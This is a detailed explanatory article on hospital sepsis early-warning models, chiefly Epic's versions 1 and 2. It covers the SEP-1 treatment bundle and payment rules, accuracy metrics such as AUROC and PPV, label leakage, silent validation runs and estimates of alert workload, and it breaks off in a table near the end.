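# Sepsis early-warning models in hospitals: accuracy, alert workload, automated protocols and the bedside nurse

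## Sepsis, its treatment bundle and how a risk score becomes a bedside task

A sepsis early-warning model is software that reads a hospital's electronic records, scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and alerts staff when the score passes a set level. Hundreds of US hospitals run one. The alert often leads directly to a bundle of blood tests, antibiotics and fluids, and nurses do much of the work between the score and the treatment.

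Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection, which may start in the lungs, the urinary tract or a surgical wound. Signs that organs are failing include falling blood pressure, reduced urine output and confusion. In septic shock, the most dangerous form, the circulation fails too. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international treatment guideline, puts the worldwide toll at about 49 million cases and 13 million sepsis-related deaths a year. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate of 1.7 million adult sepsis hospitalisations a year in the United States.

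The death rate for sepsis depends on which patients are counted, but patients with sepsis die far more often than other patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. At the University of Michigan, 7.2% of visits with sepsis ended in death in hospital, compared with 0.3% of other visits. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, the figures were 9.6% and 0.4%.

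### Why the early signs mislead

No single test can establish whether a patient has sepsis. Blood cultures grow an organism in only about 10–20% of sepsis patients, according to Prescott and colleagues, and the patient may not be able to wait for the result. The early signs are a fast pulse, fast breathing, a changed temperature and falling blood pressure, but pain, bleeding, dehydration and heart failure can each cause several of these.

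Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, show that real cases are often unclear. Clinicians reviewed the charts of 590 emergency patients at four teaching hospitals who met Medicare's criteria for sepsis. Only 30% had a measured fever on arrival. About half also had another acute illness, most often new or worsening cancer, heart failure, a salt imbalance or an abnormal heart rhythm. In roughly a quarter of cases, the reviewers judged from the record of the whole stay that an illness other than bacterial infection was the main reason the patient had come in. Prescott and colleagues similarly report that 10–30% of patients whom clinicians first treat for sepsis turn out to have a non-infectious or non-bacterial condition. Software that learns from the same pulse rates and blood counts has the same difficulty distinguishing these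 conditions from sepsis.

### The bundle, SEP-1 and the money

The sepsis bundle is the set of tests and treatments due within hours of suspected sepsis. SEP-1, the US Medicare quality measure, records whether hospitals complete it on time. Rhee and colleagues set out SEP-1's requirements as follows.

| Due within | Element | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Lactate measurement (a blood chemical that rises when tissues are short of oxygen) | Everyone |
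| 3 hours | Blood cultures | Everyone |
| 3 hours | Antibiotics | Everyone |
| 3 hours | Intravenous fluid, 30 mL per kg of body weight | Patients with low blood pressure or lactate of 4.0 mmol/L or more |
| 6 hours | Second lactate | Patients whose first lactate was above 2.0 mmol/L |
| 6 hours | Vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) | Patients in septic shock whose pressure stays low |
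| 6 hours | Documented re-examination of fluid status or circulation | Patients in septic shock |

The SEP-1 clock starts at "time zero", the moment when the last of three findings appears in the chart: a documented suspicion of infection, two signs of inflammation, and one sign of organ dysfunction, all within six hours of one another. SEP-1 calls this combination "severe sepsis". Sepsis-3, the 2016 consensus definition that most researchers use, has different criteria, and a model's measured accuracy changes with the definition. A case passes SEP-1 only if every required step is completed, so a hospital that gives the right antibiotic in twenty minutes but forgets the second lactate test fails the case.

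SEP-1 began in 2015 as a measure that hospitals only had to report, and their results have been public since 2018, as Chanu Rhee explained in Healio's *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern among experts* (2023). It now also affects payment. HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary of the current rule by the hospital finance managers' association, lists SEP-1 among the six safety measures in Medicare's value-based purchasing programme for every fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. Under that programme, Medicare withholds 2% of each participating hospital's base operating payments, about $1.9 billion across 2,448 hospitals in fiscal 2027, and redistributes all of it according to a total performance score. Medicare estimates that about 48% of the hospitals will get back less than it withheld. SEP-1 is one measure among many,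 so it affects only a fraction of the 2%. Care during calendar 2026 counts towards payment in fiscal 2028. Readmissions after sepsis will start to count in a separate penalty scheme in fiscal 2030, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026).

Mean hospital compliance with SEP-1 is about 49%, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*.

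### What the 2026 guideline asks for

Prescott and colleagues recommend that every hospital run a sepsis improvement programme that includes screening of acutely ill, high-risk patients. They also suggest, more cautiously, a "code sepsis", in which a positive screen summons a team to the bedside to speed up diagnosis and treatment. They give artificial intelligence only two sentences in the screening section, noting the growing interest in it and leaving its evaluation to future comparative studies. A hospital that buys a prediction model can therefore cite the guideline to support screening in general, but not to support the model.

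The panel bases the timing of antibiotics on how likely sepsis is and whether the patient is in shock. Patients with possible, probable or definite septic shock should receive antibiotics immediately, ideally within one hour of recognition, as should patients with probable or definite sepsis without shock. When sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, clinicians should investigate quickly and give antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. When infection is unlikely and there is no shock, the panel suggests delaying antibiotics and monitoring the patient closely.

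The payment rule, SEP-1, scores both lactate measurement and the 30 mL/kg of fluid. But in the guideline, Prescott and colleagues grade both as conditional recommendations and write that such recommendations are less likely to suit rigid performance metrics.

### How much does an hour matter?

Dutta and colleagues repeat a widely quoted figure that each hour of delay in treatment goes with a 4% increase in mortality. If that is a relative increase, as such figures usually are, a patient with a 10% risk of death would face a 10.4% risk after an hour's delay. Across a country, that small difference would add up to many deaths.

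The figure comes from observational research, in which nobody assigned patients to fast or slow treatment. *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* covers 15,317 emergency patients treated between 1998 and 2022. Among patients given antibiotics within an hour, 35.9% died in hospital, compared with 47.4% of those who waited longer. After the researchers adjusted for severity of illness and other differences, the hazard of death was only about 6% lower for patients treated within an hour (hazard ratio 0.936, 95% confidence interval 0.891 to 0.982). The risk rose more noticeably when the wait exceeded three hours.

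Adjustment is hard here because the bias can run in either direction. Doctors treat the sickest patients fastest, which can make early treatment look harmful. In *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, patients with probable sepsis and likely shock received antibiotics after a median of 1.7 hours, and 23.2% died or moved to hospice care. Those with probable sepsis but no likely shock waited a median of 2.8 hours, and 5.0% died or moved to hospice care. Rhee and colleagues found a bias in the opposite direction, because patients with confusing, complicated cases get slower care and also die more often. In their raw data, patients whose care met SEP-1 had 40% lower odds of death. After adjustment for age, other diseases, severity and the complexity of the case, the odds ratio was 1.08, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.91. With 590 patients,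 the result is compatible with a real benefit or with none, but it shows that better survival among patients whose care met SEP-1 is not enough to establish that compliance saves lives.

Two randomised trials have tested giving antibiotics sooner. Prescott and colleagues describe one with 872 emergency patients, in which a one-hour bundle brought antibiotics forward by 73 minutes, but the effect on deaths was too uncertain to interpret. In the other, ambulance crews gave antibiotics 96 minutes sooner, and 28-day mortality did not differ. Both trials enrolled mainly patients without shock, who had less to gain. The panel rates the evidence on timing as very low certainty but still strongly recommends speed in shock and in probable sepsis, because the disease is so dangerous. That seems defensible for a patient in shock, but it is a weaker reason to rush antibiotics into a patient whom an algorithm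 has flagged and no clinician yet suspects of having sepsis.

The appeal of automation is still easy to understand. Every delay occurs at a point where a person has to notice something, reach someone or remember a task. Among the 255 cases that failed SEP-1 in Rhee and colleagues' sample, 79 failed on fluid volume, 50 on a missing second lactate measurement and 42 on late antibiotics. A missing second lactate is partly a scheduling failure, and computers are good at scheduling. SEP-1 results are also public, scored all-or-nothing and tied to money, so hospitals have reasons to use software to track deadlines whatever the trials eventually find.

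### From checklists to learned scores

The older screens are rules that a nurse can work out by hand. SIRS, the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, is based on temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cells, and abnormalities in any two make a positive screen. JPS Health Network's *ED Sepsis Algorithm*, a one-page chart from a Texas hospital system, sets the limits at a temperature below 96.8°F or above 100.9°F, a heart rate above 90, more than 20 breaths a minute, and a white count below 4 or above 12 (or more than 10% immature cells). Climbing the stairs may raise a person's heart rate and breathing rate enough to screen positive.

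SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, grades the failure of six organ systems from laboratory and bedside data. Under Sepsis-3, a rise of two points marks organ dysfunction. SOFA takes too much work for routine screening, so a later, shorter version, qSOFA ("quick SOFA"), checks only for fast breathing, low systolic blood pressure and altered mental state. qSOFA misses too many cases, and Prescott and colleagues recommend against using it as the only screening tool. They prefer SIRS or a general early-warning score, such as NEWS (the National Early Warning Score), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs.

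Machine-learning scores replace the fixed rule with a pattern that software finds in past patients' records. The most widespread come from Epic, the health-record company. Version 1 of its Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, is a regression model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Version 2, from 2022, combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can train it on its own patients. According to Dutta and colleagues, its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, medications, procedures and nurses' charted assessments. The output is a number from 0 to 100 that ranks patients and should not be read as a percentage risk.

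Hospitals are moving to version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, but many were still using version 1 in August 2025. In May 2025, Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 78 organisations used version 2 and 125 used version 1. Wong and colleagues report Epic's count for August: 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### One patient, nine steps

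In this invented example, a 71-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. Her hospital has set its alert threshold at 30.

| Time | Step | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | Charts vital signs: 101.3°F, pulse 112, 22 breaths a minute, blood pressure 104/60 | **Nurse** |
| 14:15 | Recalculates the risk score, which rises from 12 to 38 | Software |
| 14:15 | Registers that the score has crossed the threshold | Software |
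| 14:20 | Shows an alert on the open chart | Software |
| 14:25 | Assesses the patient: shivering, clear-headed, wound red and tender | **Nurse** |
| 14:35 | Phones the physician | **Nurse** |
| 14:50 | Examines her, documents a suspected wound infection, signs the orders | Physician |
| 15:00 | Draws blood for lactate and cultures, before any antibiotic | **Nurse** |
| 15:35 | Gives the antibiotic once the pharmacy has released it | **Nurse** |

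The nurse performs five of the nine steps, including the first. Epic's software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, using only what is in the record. If the nurse had taken those vital signs at 14:05 but not charted them until 15:00, the alert would have come an hour later. In some hospitals, a standing order would also let her draw the blood before the phone call.

At 15:25 the lactate comes back at 2.6. This is the first sign of organ dysfunction in the chart, so it sets SEP-1's time zero, more than an hour after the alert. The antibiotic is well within the time limit. Because her blood pressure has not dropped and her lactate is below 4.0, the measure does not require the fluid, but it does require a second lactate by 21:25. If the ward changes shift at 19:00, that task passes to a nurse who did not see the alert.

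### Reading the accuracy figures

This patient's alert was correct, but most are false alarms. Wong and colleagues' results from the University of Michigan show why, using version 2 of the software at the threshold where its *sensitivity*, the share of sepsis cases it flags, was 60%. About 41 of every 1,000 hospital visits there involve sepsis, and the software flags 25 of them and misses 16. It correctly leaves 83% of the other 959 visits unflagged, a share called the *specificity*. The remaining 17%, or 163 visits, are false alarms. Staff therefore see 188 flagged patients, of whom 25 have sepsis. The *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged cases that turn out to be sepsis, is 13%.

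Simple risk scores, like machine-learning models, can have a low PPV. Prescott and colleagues cite a comparison of simple scores on 221,429 ambulance records, in which NEWS2, the revised NEWS, did best. It had a sensitivity of 73.1%, a specificity of 81.6% and a PPV of 6.5%. qSOFA had a sensitivity of 23.1%. When a condition is rare, even a modest error rate among the many patients without it produces far more false alarms than true ones.

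Vendors and researchers usually report a different figure first, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Michigan's was 0.82. A hospital cannot work out from the AUROC how many false alarms its nurses will face, because it summarises how well the score ranks patients across all possible thresholds and does not depend on how common sepsis is.

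*Lead time* is how long before a chosen event the alert fires, so it depends on which event is chosen. At Oregon Health & Science University, another of Wong and colleagues' sites, the median correct alert came 10.3 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. The median fell to 3.4 hours when measured against the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, a sign that clinicians already suspected something. For about a quarter of those patients, the alert gave essentially no head start.

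## Testing whether the risk score is accurate in a given hospital

The accuracy figures that come with a sepsis score were measured on other hospitals' patients. Whether they hold on a particular ward depends on what data the software uses, what it was trained to predict, and how local doctors and nurses order tests and keep charts. For example, outside researchers have tested both of Epic's models on hundreds of thousands of hospital visits and reported very different results.

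### How Epic's models produce a score

A model like Epic's is trained on the records of past patients. The *inputs* are the facts that were in the chart at a given moment, such as the latest pulse and blood count. The *label* is the outcome the model should have predicted. Training adjusts the model's internal settings until its predictions from the inputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model then uses those settings to score new patients.

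Epic built version 1 of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, a physician and informatics researcher, explained the weaknesses in how Epic labelled sepsis cases. Epic counted every stay that a hospital had billed as sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals and even between departments. It also set the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

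The inputs made this worse because they included antibiotics. Suppose a doctor sees a confused patient with a cough at 10:00, suspects sepsis, and orders antibiotics at 10:10. Antibiotics often went with sepsis in the training records, so the order raises the next score and triggers an alert at 10:15. The alert would count as correct, but the doctor has learned nothing from it. Researchers call this problem *label leakage* because the inputs contain part of the answer the model is supposed to predict. In University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), researchers who had tested version 1 suspected that some of its input data encoded clinicians' own suspicions, perhaps unintentionally.

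Epic began work on version 2 in February 2021 and adopted the Sepsis-3 definition as the label. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when the company developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2 uses 66 features drawn from 900 candidate variables. The model consists of decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions about those features, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A pulse of 110 can therefore affect the score differently at age 25 than at age 85, which a plain weighted sum does not allow.

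A hospital can use version 2 as Epic supplies it or train it on its own patients first. Dutta and colleagues trained it on local patients at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Epic fixed the model's structure, inputs and training settings. The hospital group's staff matched each input to a field in their own records, a step where mismatches are an obvious risk. They then trained the model on about 250,000 adult encounters from the first five months of 2023. If the oxygen field was empty, the software assumed that the patient was breathing room air. It left other missing values blank, because this kind of tree-based model can work with them.

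Wong and colleagues write that version 2 addressed the earlier concerns about method, and name antibiotics as one of version 1's problems. But Dutta and colleagues still list medication administration and procedures among version 2's inputs. So a hospital has good reason to check for itself whether the score rises before or after its clinicians act.

### From version 1 to version 2

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Of the 843 sepsis cases it flagged, only 183 were patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

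Singh said that the two sides had used different definitions of sepsis and its onset, and that Epic's was not the clinically meaningful one. He did not accuse Epic of making calculation errors.

Five years later, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. To make the sites comparable, the researchers used the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each one. PPV was then 13% to 26% for version 2, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. All four systems had trained version 2 on their own records beforehand, so the study did not test how it performs without that step.

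| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold giving 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because no blood count was ready | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Median lead time before clinicians' first order | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

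A hospital should not copy another's settings. Michigan, for example, would have caught well under 60% of its sepsis cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from version 2 of its sepsis model in a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because those scores were erratic in its own tests. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model gave no usable warning for them, so its 60% sensitivity among the remaining cases means it detected about 42% of all sepsis cases there. The same calculation gives 51% at Oregon, 54% at Emory and 48% at MetroHealth. Many of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that staff needed no alert, but a hospital should know how many such patients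 it has. The number depends partly on how quickly its emergency department draws blood and its laboratory reports the result.

### Step 1: choose a definition of sepsis

Testing a model on tens of thousands of visits requires a definition of sepsis that a computer can apply to the records. Dutta and colleagues compared three such definitions, using version 2 on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024. Sepsis-3 is the research definition, and SEP-1 is the Medicare definition. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed the third, the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), to track sepsis across populations. It requires both sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction. The PPVs and lead times below are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

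| Definition | Cases | AUROC | PPV | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| ASE | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The same software's accuracy on the same patients is excellent under one definition of sepsis and fairly good under another. AUROC was highest under SEP-1, probably because its criteria use abnormal vital signs and laboratory values, which are also the model's inputs. But PPV was lower under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3, because fewer than half as many visits met the SEP-1 definition.

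A hospital should choose its sepsis definition based on the purpose of the alert. If the goal is to complete the Medicare bundle on time, it should test against SEP-1, even if it also reports Sepsis-3 results for comparison with other hospitals. With either definition, clinicians should read a sample of charts, because a database query can misidentify sepsis cases. Dutta and colleagues checked their query against 35 patient records.

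Sepsis-3, as researchers compute it, misses patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated, and these are the patients an early-warning system could help most. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as possibly infected only if clinicians had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If a patient's sepsis went unrecognised and untreated, the test counts an alert as a false alarm and the absence of an alert as correct. Chart review can partly correct this problem.

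The Sepsis-3 onset time may also be too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Eight cases is a small sample, and clinicians have more time to think when reading a vignette than when working on a ward. Still, an alert 3.4 hours before Sepsis-3 onset could arrive after a careful clinician would have treated the patient.

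### Step 2: run the score silently

In silent mode, the software scores every patient but staff do not see the scores. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 this way, as did Tuttle and colleagues at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system in the Boston area.

Hiding the alerts from staff during the test keeps them from influencing the results. When alerts are live, a doctor who sees one may order a culture and antibiotics as a precaution. Those orders help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues could not avoid this risk, because their four health systems relied on the alerts for patient care and could not switch them off. They think the distortion was small, because the sepsis rate at each site stayed in line with earlier years and version 2 replaced version 1 without any other change in how staff responded.

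A silent run is also better than replaying the model on old records. When a nurse charts vital signs late but enters the time she took them, the record makes them look available to the software earlier than they were. A replay can therefore count warnings that the live model could not have given.

The test has to continue until it has collected enough sepsis cases. With 600 cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. With 60 cases, the margin is about 12 points, so the true figure could be from 48% to 72%. The two smallest rural hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them in more than five months. A hospital of that size may need to run the test for a year or more, or pool its data with similar hospitals.

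### Step 3: discard scores that came after clinicians acted

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, devised a way to test whether clinicians learn anything new from a score. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, when version 1 was running. For each patient, they found the first order suggesting that someone suspected sepsis: a lactate test, a blood culture, antibiotics or intravenous fluids. They then calculated version 1's accuracy three times, discarding more of the late scores each time.

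| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the result in the top row, but in the bottom row, which is closest to what a doctor wants from an early warning, version 1 ranked patients no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The first order was most often for lactate.

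Label leakage does not explain the whole fall, because charts also contain less information earlier in a stay. The median patient with sepsis had 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion and 79 by the time they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders and used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. Version 1's AUROC fell by 0.15, so more than half of that drop may reflect how hard it is to predict sepsis early.

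*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Texas during 2023. Version 1's alert appeared in 7,183 visits, and 2,253 of those patients (31%) had sepsis at some point. When the researchers counted only sepsis within a six-hour window, the positive predictive value was 7.6% and the sensitivity was 14.7%. The median lead time was zero minutes.

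Version 2 holds up much better under this kind of test. When Wong and colleagues moved the cutoff earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. Dutta and colleagues found no drop for Sepsis-3 when they discarded scores that came after a culture or antibiotic order. They conclude that performance before clinical recognition did not degrade significantly, but the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. Precision improved in the same analysis, which suggests that the mix of patients had also changed, so the fall is hard to interpret. A hospital that orders lactate early and often should repeat the lactate analysis on its own data.

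The method is strict because it disregards every score after the first lactate order. Some doctors order a lactate as a routine precaution and then move on to the next patient, so an alert an hour later might still prompt the antibiotics. A sensible local report would give the accuracy with and without those later scores.

### Step 4: test per visit and per score

A patient who spends five days in hospital receives about 480 scores. An *encounter-level* test produces one result for the whole visit, usually based on whether any score crossed the threshold before sepsis began. A *prediction-level* test evaluates each score separately, based on whether sepsis followed within a fixed time, called the *horizon*.

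Suppose that a patient's score crosses the threshold briefly on Monday, falls back, and stays low until sepsis begins on Friday. In Wong and colleagues' encounter-level test, this counts as a success with a lead time of four days. In a prediction-level test with a four-hour horizon, Monday's alert is false and all 16 scores in the four hours before onset are misses. At Oregon, a quarter of the alerts that counted as correct came more than 81 hours before the patient met the sepsis criteria. An alert more than three days early is unlikely to have detected the same illness.

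Results at the two levels can differ widely. With a four-hour horizon, Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 across the four sites, a sensitivity of 25% to 44%, down from 60%, and a PPV of 2% to 4%.

Tuttle and colleagues found a wider gap between accuracy per hospitalisation and accuracy per prediction. They ran version 2 silently, without local training, during 31,951 hospitalisations from August to October 2024, of which 1,049 involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86 per hospitalisation, and the PPV was 14.5% at a threshold of 25. For the same patients, the AUROC was 0.62 per prediction, and the PPV was about 4%.

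Part of the gap comes from hindsight. Tuttle and colleagues' encounter-level test used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, but nobody on the ward can know when those eight hours have started. The test ignored any false alarms the same patient had set off earlier. For patients without sepsis, it used the highest score of the whole stay.

Measured accuracy also depends on which patients are compared. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so the software had little time to raise a false alarm about them. Many had probably come to the emergency department with something minor, such as a sprained wrist, which is easy to rank below pneumonia. Half of all stays never had a score above 3. The prediction-level test instead compared patients who were still in hospital at the same hour of their stay. By the second day, most of these patients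 are ill enough to need a bed.

Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC for each hour after admission, then averaged the results, weighted by the number of patients present. Since 72% of the sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, many of the later hours in that average contain few or no cases. This probably helps explain why their figure is so much lower than the 0.84 that Dutta and colleagues reported, also with an eight-hour horizon. Other hospitals should not expect their AUROC to fall by the same amount. The lower PPV is more consistent across the studies, and it is what staff will notice.

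The encounter-level result is the right one for deciding whether to put a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay. The prediction-level result better reflects the situation of a nurse who has just received an alert and must decide whether to leave another patient to respond. If a vendor supplies only the encounter-level result, the hospital lacks the result more relevant to that nurse and most of what it needs to estimate the alert workload.

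### Step 5: check units, patient groups and hospital type

A single figure for the whole hospital can conceal large differences between its units. Dutta and colleagues' prediction-level AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Their encounter-level results show how much the overall figure owes to patients who went home:

| Type of visit | Visits | Sepsis-3 cases | AUROC |
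|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department only | 135,163 | 374 | 0.92 |
| Admitted through the emergency department | 43,247 | 4,328 | 0.75 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 919 | 0.80 |
| Admitted after an operation | 9,704 | 210 | 0.84 |
| All visits | 198,494 | 5,832 | 0.89 |

Nearly three-quarters of the sepsis cases were among patients admitted through the emergency department, where the AUROC was only 0.75. The software did worst in intensive care, where almost every patient has a fast pulse, a failing organ or both, so those signs do not separate patients with sepsis from the rest.

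The software's accuracy can depend as much on patients' age as on location. Tuttle and colleagues applied one threshold to all adults. The software caught 35% of sepsis cases among patients under 34, though that figure is rough because there were only 54 cases. It caught 67% among patients over 69, but also flagged about a third of the patients that age without sepsis. By calculation from their results, patients over 69 accounted for a quarter of the stays and about 60% of the false alarms. The software would therefore perform very differently on a ward for older people than on a ward for young adults.

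The results by race and ethnicity are more reassuring. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.92 for Black patients, 0.91 for Asian patients, 0.88 for white patients and 0.92 for Hispanic patients. Wong and colleagues found that performance varied with each group's sepsis rate, with no other major differences. But these tests rely on the same label, which leaves out sepsis that clinicians overlook. If clinicians overlook it more often in one group, the software may still look equally accurate for everyone.

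Wong and colleagues found the lowest AUROCs at Michigan and Oregon, the two sites that consist only of a *tertiary* hospital, a large referral centre that takes complicated cases. They suggest several reasons. Sepsis is harder to predict when it begins later, in someone already in hospital for another illness. At Michigan and Oregon, 39% and 44% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth. Patients at tertiary hospitals also stay longer, so they receive more scores, and each one is another chance to cross the threshold by mistake. The median visit produced 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth.

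Whether a hospital is tertiary may matter less than its mix of patients. Within Mass General Brigham, the academic centres had an AUROC of 0.88 and the community hospitals 0.90, a much smaller gap than between Michigan and MetroHealth. A lower AUROC also doesn't always mean more false alarms per true case. Oregon had the second-lowest AUROC of Wong and colleagues' four sites but the highest PPV, because sepsis was most common there. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes how researchers had already looked for causes of such differences between hospitals in version 1, using more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals.

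### Models from other developers

A model can work in a hospital without being trained on that hospital's records. Duke University in North Carolina developed Sepsis Watch from its own records of 2014 and 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, applied it to 205,005 visits to the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, and found AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960. The study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reports that at 60% sensitivity the PPV was between 16% and 24% and the average lead time was between 3.4 and 4.9 hours. The researchers counted an alert as correct only if the patient met the sepsis criteria within 12 hours, which is stricter than an encounter-level test that accepts any alert before onset.

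These are good results for a model tested in another state and a different kind of hospital, but they come from the setting where sepsis scores do best. The researchers used only the first 36 hours of visits that began in an emergency department, so Summa's wards would need a separate test. They also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour. They ran the model on past records, and several of them work at Duke, where it was developed. Their definition of sepsis required a blood-culture order, so in some cases a clinician may have suspected sepsis before the software's lead time ended.

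In *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model*, Kandaswamy, Orenstein and colleagues (2025) found that a model for children was substantially less accurate than its vendor's figures. They studied two emergency departments in a large children's health system, where the software interrupted nurses' work with an alert. They measured accuracy at the threshold the hospitals used and took account of when the alerts appeared.

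Sepsis is also much rarer in children who come to an emergency department. After the alert went live, these two departments had 331,061 visits and 1,114 sepsis cases, a rate of 0.34%. A score with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have a PPV of about 30% in a hospital where 3.5% of visits involved sepsis, but only about 4% in these departments. Kandaswamy and colleagues cite local workflows, charting habits and patient populations as reasons why published accuracy figures carry over poorly.

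## Setting the threshold and estimating alert workload

The threshold determines how many sepsis cases the software catches and how many other patients nurses have to check. A hospital can estimate both before it switches the alerts on. It needs the sensitivity, specificity and incidence (the share of visits that involve sepsis) from the silent run.

### From accuracy to nurse hours

The positive predictive value follows from those three figures:

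PPV = (sensitivity × incidence) ÷ (sensitivity × incidence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − incidence))

The part before the division sign is the share of all visits that involve sepsis and trigger an alert. The part after it adds the false alarms, giving the share of all visits that trigger an alert. Multiplying that share by the number of visits gives the number of patients someone has to assess.

At Michigan, the software flagged 188 patients per 1,000 visits, 25 of whom had sepsis. At MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, sepsis was less common (1.8% of visits), but the software's specificity was higher, at 96%. At the same 60% sensitivity, it would flag about 50 of every 1,000 visits there, including about 11 of the 18 with sepsis and 39 of the 982 without.

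Turning these counts into nurse hours requires assuming how long each assessment takes. The protocol in *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock* gives nurses five minutes from the alert to complete a preliminary assessment. Fifteen minutes is a more cautious figure, because the nurse may also have to leave another patient, repeat the vital signs, read the chart and phone a physician. Neither figure is a measurement, so a hospital should time its own staff.

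| Per 1,000 visits | Michigan | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 41 | 18 |
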